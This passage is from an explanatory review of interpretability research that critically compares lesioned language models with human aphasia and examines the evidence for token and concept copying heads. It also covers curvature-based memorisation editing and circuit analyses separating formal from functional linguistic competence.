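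It is less certain which symptoms account for the difference. When a second model, Gemma 4, rescored some of the outputs, its scores also differed between key and feed-forward damage, but the pattern across symptoms was, if anything, reversed. Roll and colleagues therefore treat the symptom names as descriptions that depend on the scorer. They also got similar results when they replaced weights with their average value instead of zero. However, the average is so close to zero that this was nearly the same lesion, so the result does little to answer the usual objections to zeroing.

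### Depth and model size

The effect of a lesion depended on its depth. Symptoms such as missing function words and word endings peaked with damage to the earliest layers, and several symptoms of lost meaning peaked with damage in the first half of the network. Sound-related and fluency symptoms, such as near-miss spellings and false starts, peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

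Roll and colleagues found this order surprising, since meaning seems higher-level than the form of words. They suggest that later layers, being closer to the output, put the content into text. The depth map deserves some caution because it scales each symptom to its own maximum, which hides how common the symptom is. Each sound-related symptom appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average, so its peak is based on few cases.

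Larger models were harder to impair. In a model with 3 billion parameters, zeroing 75% of the gate matrix in an early layer lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on grammar questions and 30 points on questions about meaning, while doing the same to the key and up matrices had little effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, no single-layer lesion produced detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Removing 25% of the gate weights in those layers caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key weights. These were small follow-up tests that did not repeat the full design. They suggest that the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage may hold in larger models, but a map of what each layer contributes to a 1-billion-parameter model can't simply be carried over to a larger one.

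### The comparison with patients

Roll and colleagues used the same scorer to mark 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. Of these, 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
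| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. Speech-language pathologists marked 306 human texts and 255 model texts by hand. Thirty-three pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with only three in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the template of a classical syndrome, but none of the model texts did.

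Damage doesn't cause all of the gap between the models and people. On prompts that asked for a few sentences of text, the group of symptoms that includes repetition and drifting off topic had an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. The models always chose the most probable next word, which makes small models repeat themselves. This repetition largely cancels out in comparisons of attention and feed-forward damage, because both lesions start from the same intact model, but it doesn't cancel out in comparisons with people. The near absence of word-finding trouble in the damaged models is better evidence of a real difference, since repetition loops can't explain it.

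Roll and colleagues then looked for the matches that the two Wang groups had reported. They compared the relative strength of the symptoms, ignoring overall rates, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Damage to the key matrix scored 0.81 against anomic aphasia, a mild type in which people mainly have trouble finding words. Gate damage scored 0.67 against Broca's aphasia, and up-matrix damage scored 0.59 against Wernicke's. Only the match with anomic aphasia remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the same key damage scored nearly as high against healthy speakers, at 0.70, so the match is poor evidence of a shared syndrome.

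A different test supported the same conclusion. An intact Gemma model predicted the words of 50 patients less well than those of 50 healthy speakers. If a lesion made the model more like a patient, this gap should shrink, but damaging the key or gate matrix barely changed it.

These results count against the idea that typical damage to a model produces typical aphasia, but they do not rule out that some particular lesion might produce it.

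### Searching for the right lesion

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for such lesions. It relies on a classifier that sorts a text into one of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types of aphasia taken together, and machine failure. The researchers trained it on 2,584 transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, along with 259 garbled outputs from models. For each target, the search has three steps:

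1. Ablate every attention head on its own and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then finds the target class.
2. Ablate the top head, then the top two, and so on, until that probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore heads that turn out to be unnecessary, until restoring any one more would bring the probability back to 0.5 or below.

The researchers tried this on seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's, or any aphasia), which makes 42 settings. The search succeeded in 38 of them. With 101 of its 1,600 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat retold *Cinderella* as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

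The researchers ran Chengcheng Wang and colleagues' older method in 36 of the 42 settings. It succeeded in 2 of those 36, while the new search succeeded in 32. Most of the advantage came from the classifier. Using the classifier to choose among the older method's weight lesions, without ablating whole heads, succeeded in 23 of the 36.

The comparison favours the new search, because the same classifier guided the search and scored its results. Human experts, a partly independent check, agreed with the classifier's label on 90% of the damaged models' answers. But the classifier correctly labelled only 42 of 92 transcripts of Wernicke's aphasia outside its training data, and it labelled "You have to ask for it!", a complete and grammatical sentence, as Broca's aphasia.

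The search also makes so many attempts that even an unlikely result is easy to find. Its last step alone could test 15,000 answers for one lesion. A useful control would be to run the same search for a style of text unrelated to brain damage. If that search succeeded as often, success with aphasia would reveal little about how a model organises language.

Testing the lesions on new prompts is more informative. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers to the other story task and to prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, whereas a patient's aphasia is not limited to retelling *Cinderella*. But the lesioned models did do worse at comprehension and repetition, and every lesion in the two Llama-2 models lowered accuracy on world history questions from about 70% to 20–27%, where guessing gives 25%. The search had found lesions that damaged the models generally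 and happened to make one answer resemble the target type.

The resemblance was also fragile. Restoring the normal output of a single ablated head while the model read the prompt usually made the answers stop matching the target type of aphasia. Of the resulting answers, 80% were machine failures and only 13% resembled healthy speech. If the heads formed a mechanism for grammar, one would expect partial repair to restore some grammar.

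### Overlap between the two lesions

The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as chance would predict. When ablating a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between the two effects.

The researchers conclude that language functions in a model are densely entangled. They may be, but the search procedure could also explain some of the overlap. Ablating a single head often leaves the answer unchanged, as it did for 1,305 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat on the *Cinderella* task. The search ranks these tied heads by their position in the network, which is the same for both targets, so two long searches will tend to add the same heads. In any case, the two lesions largely overlap and neither produces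 its original type of impairment on a new prompt, so they do not form a double dissociation.

The same researchers could make intact models sound aphasic much more reliably than lesioned ones. They averaged a model's internal activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. This is good evidence that the models represent how aphasic speech reads, but it doesn't show what happens when a part fails, since an actor can imitate aphasia with an undamaged brain.

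### From a model's missing part to the human mind

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reason in the opposite direction, from something a model lacks to a conclusion about people.

Yang and colleagues studied picture naming. In the psychologist Gary Dell's theory, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. A failure at the first stage might produce *dog* for *cat*, while a failure at the second might produce *mat*. Earlier computer models that supported the theory had both stages built in, so their success was partly due to their design. Yang's team instead used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model that was not designed to imitate speech. It chooses among words, but it outputs text tokens and has no stage for assembling sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that its errors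 would match patients' meaning-based errors but not two kinds of sound-based error.

The researchers added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and had the model name 175 pictures from a standard clinical test, for about 37 million attempts in all. The human data came from 88 patients who had named the same pictures, most of them in many sessions. For each type of response, the researchers measured whether the pictures that prompted it most often in patients also did so in the model.

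| Response to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning (*dog*) | Match | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound (*rat*) | Match | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word (*spoon*) | Match | 0.44 |
| No response | Left open | 0.42 |
| Invented word that resembles the target (*cag*) | Left open | 0.35 |
| Real word that only sounds similar (*mat*) | No match | 0.11 |
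| Invented word unlike the target | No match | 0.08 |

The six higher correlations were significant and the last two were not. Yang and colleagues conclude that choosing a word and assembling its sounds are separable stages in people. Comparing individual pictures improves on earlier work, because a model could make each type of error as often as patients do and still fail on different pictures. But the conclusion depends on the two null results, which could have explanations other than a missing sound stage.

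### What else could explain the two null results

The non-significant correlations may still reflect a weak match. With noise in layer 19, the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27. This is the highest of 40 layers, so selection has inflated it somewhat. But Yang and colleagues also picked the best condition for each of four smaller models, and they counted correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct naming as a match. The gap between the two groups of errors is also less clear than it looks when the correlations are divided into significant and non-significant. A rough test that treats the correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between 0.32, the lowest of the six, and 0.11.

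Noise in the patients' scores could hide a match as well:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's rates × reliability of the patients' rates)

Yang and colleagues report a reliability above 0.998 for the model's rates but give no figure for the patients' rates. If the true correlation for similar-sounding words were 0.35, the reliability of the patients' rates would have to be as low as 0.1 to produce the observed correlation of 0.11. That seems too low for an average over 88 people, so noise may be part of the explanation but probably not all of it. Splitting the patients into two halves and correlating their rates would show how much noise contributes.

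The six matches may also have a simple explanation, which is that some pictures are hard for everyone. *Stethoscope* and *microscope* were difficult for both patients and model, and a hard picture tends to produce more errors of most kinds. If all six correlations reflect difficulty, they amount to one finding. Difficulty would also explain the match for invented words that resemble the target, which Dell's theory assigns to the sound stage. Yang and colleagues accept that difficulty links the two systems here, and infer that the sound stage has internal divisions. It is at least as likely that the boundary between matches and non-matches doesn't follow the boundary between the stages. They could test the difficulty explanation by checking whether the correlations remain after controlling for each picture's overall error rate.

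Besides lacking a sound stage, LLaVA has no mouth to control and no speech to plan, and its similar-sounding errors may result by accident from the way damage garbles text tokens. Any of these differences could keep those errors from matching the ones people with aphasia make. The model may also have some information about sound, since English spelling follows pronunciation fairly closely and language models learn a good deal about spelling. Yang and colleagues reply that such information can't amount to a sound stage because the similar-sounding errors don't match. But they also use the missing stage to explain the mismatch, so their argument needs independent evidence, such as a probe for speech sounds inside the model.

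The prediction was also not entirely blind, because the same group had already found that similar-sounding errors were unusually scarce in damaged models. The pattern of six matches depends on the software. When the researchers ran LLaVA through a second program, written to compare several models, only one or two categories matched. Nearly all of LLaVA's errors under that program were unrelated words, which left few errors of other kinds to compare. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is hard to call the pattern a property of the model.

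If all these doubts were resolved, the result would show that some human errors depend on information about sound, which the model lacks. It would not show that people process sound in a separate stage, because a single system that processed meaning and sound together would make the same errors. Yang and colleagues propose a better experiment, adding a sound component to a model to see whether the missing matches appear. Comparing this model with a second copy that has an equally large component trained on something else would show whether sound made the difference.

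### How alike are they?

Roll and colleagues hold that the differences between damaged models and patients far outweigh the similarities. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes models as functionally analogous to brains but warns against equating their parts with brain regions. Yang and colleagues find that only some of the errors damaged models make closely resemble those of patients.

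Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Roll and colleagues measured what ordinary damage does, whereas the classifier-guided search was for the most aphasia-like answer that any set of heads could produce. Both results can be true, just as a few unusual lesions among thousands can produce a double dissociation in a network with a single route. Yang and colleagues measured which pictures cause difficulty, and they agree with Roll and colleagues about how patients and models fail. Except on pictures where both mostly gave no response, the patients' most common error was never the model's.

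Roll and colleagues have the better case on the larger claim, that models and brains divide up language in similar ways. A syndrome is defined by what a patient can still do as well as what the patient has lost, and Broca's aphasia differs from Wernicke's partly because comprehension survives better. The published scores for each lesion in the classifier-guided study allow a rough check. Models with a Broca lesion got a median of 2 out of 15 comprehension and repetition items right, and models with a Wernicke lesion got 4, which is, if anything, the reverse of the human pattern. However, the items require a written answer, so a model that can no longer write one will fail even if it has understood the question. A fairer test would compare the probabilities the damaged model assigns to the right and wrong answers, without requiring it to write anything.

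## Two routes for copying text: a worked case

The aphasia studies started from symptoms and looked for damage that would reproduce them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead started with the hypothesis that language models have two ways of copying text from earlier in a prompt, one token at a time or a whole word at a time by its meaning. They found components that seemed to carry out each kind of copying, then tested what failed without them. The hypothesis came from the two-route theory of reading, in which a reader either looks up a whole word or sounds it out piece by piece.

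### How a head copies

Researchers already knew about heads that copy single tokens, which they call induction heads. Suppose that a prompt contains the word *waxwing*, split into the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*, and that another *w* appears later. The copying takes three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of *ax* now holds the information that *w* came just before.
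2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new *w* attends to the position that has *w* on record as its previous token, which is the position of *ax*.
3. The head copies *ax* to the current position, making it more probable as the next token.

Copying token by token works even for nonsense, because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. But it can't translate the French *pommes de terre* into *potatoes*, since the English tokens don't appear in the French.

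A concept head would instead copy words as units. Earlier research suggests that a model combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word, usually stored at the last token. The concept head attends to that token and copies the representation, which later layers can turn back into tokens in the same language or another.

### Two copying scores

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find both kinds of head. A head that carries only the next token should make only that token more probable, but a head that carries a whole word should also make the token after that more probable.

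Take *cardinals*, which Feucht and colleagues use as an example of a word with two tokens, *card* and *inals*. In this shortened version of the test, three arbitrary tokens come before it:

1. The clean prompt is *tin*, *of*, *red*, *card*, *inals*, then a line break, then *tin*, *of*, *red*, *card*. The model can predict *inals* because it has already seen the sequence.
2. In the corrupted prompt, random tokens replace everything before the line break, so nothing suggests *inals* in particular.
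3. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves one head's activity at the second *red*.
4. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and substitutes the saved activity at *red*.
5. One position later, at *card*, the researcher checks how much the substitution has raised the probability of *inals*.

If the probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.0013, the head scores 0.0011 for this word. Copying *card* can't explain the rise, because *card* is already there in both versions of the corrupted run. The concept copying score averages this over many words:

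concept copying score = average of [P(second token of the word, head patched) − P(second token of the word, head not patched)]

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of a word and measures the token that comes immediately next:

token copying score = average of [P(first random token, head patched) − P(first random token, head not patched)]

The words were 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of facts. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, and the next best scored about a tenth as much. Single heads have tiny effects, and the ranking depends on averaging over many words. As a control, the researchers measured whether any head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of that for real words, so the concept heads do more than copy arbitrary lists of tokens.

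Heads with high scores on one measure rarely had high scores on the other. The two scores were uncorrelated in one model and negatively correlated in the other three. The heads' attention, which neither score uses, also fit the hypothesis. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy *windowpane* (*window*, *p*, *ane*), its top token heads attended to *window* and its top concept heads to *ane*. Across all heads in that model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to a word's last token (0.44).

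### What failed without each set of heads

The ablation tests used a different task. The prompt gave ten words, then a second list with nine answers, and the model had to supply the tenth. Feucht and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts for each version of the task on Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They replaced the activity of the top heads in one ranking with its average over random documents, and gradually increased the number of heads. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

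| Task | Example | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English | *neige* → *snow* | Fails | Survives |
| Give a synonym | *dangerous* → *hazardous* | Fails | Survives |
| Give an antonym | *messy* → *neat* | Fails | Survives |
| Capitalise an English word | *peach* → *Peach* | Survives | Survives |
| Copy an English word | *coin* → *coin* | Survives | Survives |
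| Copy random tokens | *ence Camer* → *ence Camer* | Survives | Fails |

This is a double dissociation within one network. It passes the crossover test, so a single resource that helps with both translation and nonsense copying can't explain it. Unlike a comparison of two patients, the gradual ablation also shows how performance changes as damage increases. Translation declined as more concept heads were removed, while nonsense copying stayed roughly level. Ashby and Bamber showed that a single system, as they define it, can't produce this pattern.

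The model can still copy ordinary English after either ablation, presumably because either route can copy it, just as KT and WB could both read regular words. Ablating both sets of heads would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the model should then fail to copy even ordinary words.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

When researchers ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, about 3% of its heads, the model began to paraphrase sentences it would normally have copied exactly. They gave it a sentence in which a narrator has reread his comments on a poet's lines. The damaged model kept most of the meaning but dropped the phrase *not without pleasure* and changed *in many cases* to *many times*. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a four-line Python loop, rewrote it as a single line that did the same thing.

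Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which people can understand written words but make errors of meaning when they read them aloud. One patient read *canary* as "parrot". The resemblance is looser here than in the ablation results, because the model mostly rearranged phrases, while the patient substituted single words.

The paraphrases are also selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often they occur. The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because that produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether. The other three models' versions of the Python loop were not equivalent to the original. With 32 token heads ablated, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words when they had to write out a whole list of English words. The models may therefore have kept copying ordinary English in the main test partly because the prompt already contained nine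 answers.

### Why this is better evidence than errors alone

The researchers chose the heads before the ablation tests, using different material, so they did not search through thousands of lesions for a double dissociation. Each set of heads also serves as a control for the other, because if ablating that many heads simply broke the model, both ablations would harm the same tasks.

Token heads were scored on how they copied random tokens, so removing them was almost certain to impair nonsense copying. Concept heads were scored on how they helped to copy names exactly, which involved no translation or synonyms. The failure of translation and synonym tasks without concept heads is therefore more surprising, and stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

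Even so, translation could fail for reasons other than a loss of meaning. Models also have function vector heads, which carry information about what task to perform, and ablating those harms translation too. To tell these roles apart, Feucht and colleagues saved the activity of Llama-2-7b's concept heads while it translated *niño* from Spanish to Italian, then substituted it for those heads' activity while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for *child*, so the concept heads had changed the word's meaning but not the output language.

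Substituting the activity of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one had the opposite effect, changing the output language to English but keeping the meaning. This result was less reliable, since the same method did not switch the output from Chinese to Italian. In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function vector head by a wide margin, so the two roles are not fully separate.

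### Where the two routes overlap

Some heads copy both tokens and concepts. The head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b also attended to the end of *windowpane*, and every model had a few heads among the top 64 in both rankings. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the best concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that one kind may develop from the other.

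The separation is also weaker for single-token words. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads harmed the translation of these words less than that of longer ones. This makes sense because the next token is also the end of the word, so a head that attends to one attends to the other. Some separation remained, however, so word length doesn't fully explain the contrast between the tasks.

The four models do not agree completely:

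| Model | Departure from the predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | None of note in the main test |
| Llama-3-8b | Capitalising words seems to use both sets of heads |
| OLMo-2-7b | Ablating concept heads also harms nonsense copying |
| Pythia-6.9b | Ablating token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms |

Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suggest that Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Testing one model at several stages of training would check this better than comparing models from different developers.

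The results are good evidence of separable mechanisms in the two Llama models and weaker evidence in OLMo-2-7b. In Pythia-6.9b, the double dissociation is doubtful. The results do not show that the two routes use mostly separate components in any of the models, because the experiments ablated only attention heads and both routes may depend on the same feed-forward layers.

### Later tests of the two routes

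The lists of heads are probably incomplete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five induction heads, identified one at a time, accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to copy from its prompt. Ablating a larger group of heads, which the researchers had chosen from the weights, removed nearly all of that ability, although the group's other members had almost no effect individually. Both copying scores are also calculated for one head at a time, so they could miss heads that matter only as a group.

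*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, looked for the two routes in a different task. The researchers gave models short passages about, for example, a technician referred to as *they* and a customer referred to as *she*, then asked for the technician's pronoun. A model might retrieve the pronoun together with the technician, as a concept head would, or repeat the most recent pronoun, as a token head would. Ablating 11 concept heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 80% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads had no effect. But in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

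The token route was harder to locate. In the smallest OLMo model, accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after 72 heads were ablated, and ablating 72 random heads instead lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a single token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the routes compete, so disabling one can help the other. Their study supports a localised concept route in several models, but it is not a replication of the double dissociation, because they selected new heads, used only 50 test prompts for each route, and tested each set of heads only on its own kind of prompt.

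Another experiment changed the training instead of damaging a finished model. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters but ignored its errors wherever an induction head could have predicted the next token, which was 31.7% of the text. The model still developed concept heads, but its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below that of an ordinarily trained model. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the worked examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

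A control shows that it mattered which errors training ignored. After 5,000 training steps, a model trained while ignoring the same number of randomly chosen positions repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. The model trained without practice at copying scored 13.3%. Strong token copying therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for concept heads to form, regardless of what happened in OLMo-2-7b. But both models were weak at the tasks closest to the original test, averaging 6.1% and 4.3% on translation. Nobody has tried the reverse training, which would suppress concept copying but not token copying.

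The heads' weights also reflect the proposed division. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the weights of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b into a filter for the model's internal representations. With the filter, *Athens − Greece + China* came closest to *Beijing*, and analogies of this kind worked 80% of the time, up from 47% without it. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as *coding − code + dance = dancing*. Plural nouns worked with either filter, perhaps because a plural changes both meaning and spelling. These results are a useful check on what the heads carry, but they come from the same laboratory and only one model.

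### Memorised text and reasoning

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) is a comparable study that separates reciting memorised text from reasoning, but its evidence for two mechanisms is weaker. It divides the weights of OLMo-2 7B into components by their curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss changes when a component changes, averaged over many texts. Components that the model uses for many texts have high average curvature. A component needed to recite one passage has low average curvature, because it matters greatly for that passage but hardly at all for others.

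They removed low-curvature components from the feed-forward layers at three depths, then compared the edited model's scores with the original's:

| Type of task | Share of original score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

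The edit could impair arithmetic while leaving the reasoning intact. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall, like recitation, depend on specialised components, whether or not the model has memorised the particular answer.

The results form a gradient and show only half of a double dissociation, because no edit spared recitation and abolished reasoning. Recitation may therefore simply be more fragile, like the complex maze habit in Lashley's rats. Strict scoring, however, explains little of the drop in recitation. The edited model recited 16% of a set of historical quotations without a wrong token, and the figure rose only to 24% when Merullo and colleagues also accepted answers that matched at least three-quarters of the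 quotation.

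## Checking the inference against circuit analysis

The most prominent claim about separate mechanisms in language models concerns two kinds of linguistic competence, which Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of a language right, such as knowing that *blick* could be an English word but *bnick* could not, or that *the dogs in my bedroom* takes *are* and not *is*. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people, none of which is specific to language.

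"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" argued that the models of the time had nearly mastered the form of English but were much less reliable at using it. GPT-3 wrote fluent sentences and could add two-digit numbers, but did poorly with three-digit ones. Models also recognised the correct form of *the better the syntax, the better the semantics*, yet had trouble inferring from it that improving the syntax would improve the semantics.

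In people, the two kinds of competence depend on different parts of the brain. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*) found that the brain's language areas hardly respond to logical reasoning and that two patients with severe aphasia could still reason logically. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that language models might also need or benefit from separate mechanisms. Developers can build in this separation, for instance by attaching a calculator (architectural modularity), or it may develop during training (emergent modularity). Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without this separation could in principle behave the same way.

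The gap between form and use is a selective failure, so the usual objections apply. Reasoning may just be harder than grammar, or rarer in the training text. The gap has also narrowed. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading models have matched or surpassed people on benchmarks of advanced mathematics and programming. Neither the gap nor its narrowing shows how a model divides grammar and reasoning among its internal components.

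### How researchers find a circuit

In philosophy of science, a mechanism is an organised system of parts whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon. Millière and Buckner explain that in a language model, the phenomenon is the model's behaviour on a task, and the mechanism is usually a circuit, a subset of the network that causes this behaviour.

Hanna and colleagues, who objected to the ablation evidence for the supposed language network, used circuits to test for a division between form and use. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, every attention head, every feed-forward layer and the output. Each component adds its result to the residual stream, which all later components read, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

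One of their examples uses an invented noun. The clean input is *First, there was one trult. Now, there are two*, and the right continuation is *trults*. The corrupted input, *First, there were two trults. Now, there is one*, calls for *trult*. The model's margin is its score for *trults* minus its score for *trult*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the full model on the clean input. The margin is 3.51.
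2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the activity of every component. The margin is −2.41.
3. Estimate how much each edge affects the margin.
4. Keep the edges with the largest estimated effects as a candidate circuit.
5. Run the clean input again, but let every edge outside the circuit carry the saved activity from the corrupted input. The margin is 3.29.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance the circuit retains:

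faithfulness = (circuit's margin − corrupted margin) ÷ (full model's margin − corrupted margin)

Here the value is (3.29 + 2.41) ÷ (3.51 + 2.41) = 0.96. A value below 1 means that the circuit lacks some edges that support the right answer, while a value above 1 means that it lacks some edges that work against the right answer.

Step 3 needs a shortcut, because corrupting each edge in turn would take a separate run for every edge in the model. Researchers instead estimate all the effects at once:

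estimated effect of an edge = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (sensitivity of the margin to the receiver's input)

Both brackets are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose corruption changes the sender's output by −0.6 in one entry and 0.5 in another. If the margin rises by 2 for each unit of the first entry and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the estimate is (−0.6 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = −1.7. The sensitivity may change with the activity, so Hanna and colleagues average it over several points between the clean and corrupted activity. They rank edges by the size of the effect and ignore its sign, because an edge that opposes the right answer is also part of how the model handles the task.

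Ablating a component shows what a model can't do without it, while faithfulness measures what the model can do when only a few connections carry the right information. Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient for a task, but faithfulness tests only whether they are sufficient. A faithful circuit may not be necessary, because the model could contain a second circuit that would do the task equally well.

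### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks for each kind of competence:

| Kind | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Make a verb agree with its subject | *The keys on the cabinet* → *are* |
| Formal | Choose a pronoun | *Maria said that* → *she* |
| Formal | Avoid *ever* where the grammar forbids it | *The customer that the managers liked has* → *never* |
| Formal | Name a category | *Roses are a type of* → *flower* |
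| Formal | Form the plural or singular of an invented noun | *two* → *trults* |
| Functional | Work out who receives something | The Mary-and-John task |
| Functional | Track which object is in which box | *Box F contains the* → *apple* |
| Functional | Recall the colour of an object | *What color is the textbook?* → *orange* |
| Functional | Give a later year | *from the year 1842 to the year 18* → *43* or above |
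| Functional | Name a capital | *France, whose capital,* → *Paris* |

The researchers also ran the capital task in reverse, from city to country. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task in each model, the researchers used 500 examples to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuits were small, averaging from 0.40% of the model's edges for pronouns to 4.75% for categories.

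If a model has one mechanism for language and others for reasoning and knowledge, the formal circuits should share many edges with one another and few with the functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues measured this as:

overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 edges have an overlap of 20 ÷ 180 = 0.11. The researchers also measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks. A formal circuit should do fairly well on other formal tasks and badly on functional ones.

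| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlaps give little support to the idea of a single language mechanism. Formal circuits share only slightly more with one another than with functional circuits. When the researchers grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap, the task about years joined three of the formal tasks, and the category task joined the functional ones, though some linguists would already count knowing that roses are flowers as knowledge of the world. The overlaps are not just chance, since most circuits overlapped with randomly generated ones by less than 0.02.

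The division was clearer when the researchers ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group, which contained no functional tasks. Raising the required faithfulness to 90% gave the same result. The division was even sharper when they built circuits from whole components, or from single numbers in the components' outputs. Those circuits were much larger, at 12% to 40% of the model, so they were more likely to include whatever another task needed.

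The division is only relative, however. A typical formal circuit retains at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task but only 11% on another formal task. A circuit that loses this much when the task changes, for example from verbs to pronouns, is too specialized to count as a general-purpose language system.

### Why the two measures disagree

Overlap gives every edge the same weight. Two circuits may share 20 edges that carry most of the relevant information, or 20 that hardly matter, and the overlap is 0.11 in both cases. Cross-task faithfulness reflects this difference, because a circuit will perform another task better if it contains the edges that matter most for that task.

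Unequal circuit sizes also limit the overlap. Even if the category circuit contained every edge of the pronoun circuit, their overlap would be only 0.40 ÷ 4.75 = 0.08. The same calculation with average circuit sizes gives a median maximum overlap of about 0.33 for two formal tasks, 0.46 for one formal and one functional task, and 0.55 for two functional tasks. Relative to the maximum possible, formal circuits therefore overlap more than the raw medians suggest. Hanna and colleagues also calculated how much of each circuit the others contain, but the results mostly reflected circuit size.

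Circuits for very similar tasks can also have quite different edges. In Llama-3-8B, circuits for three versions of the year task (wars, prices and bare number sequences) overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31. In earlier work on a smaller model, circuits for such versions could perform one another's tasks well. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore weaker evidence of separation than it looks.

Low faithfulness on another task is also ambiguous. Two tasks may share nearly all their machinery, as in Chater's food allergy example, yet a circuit for one will fail at the other if it lacks a single part that the other needs. High faithfulness can also mislead, since a circuit may do well partly because it leaves out components that normally make the right answer less likely.

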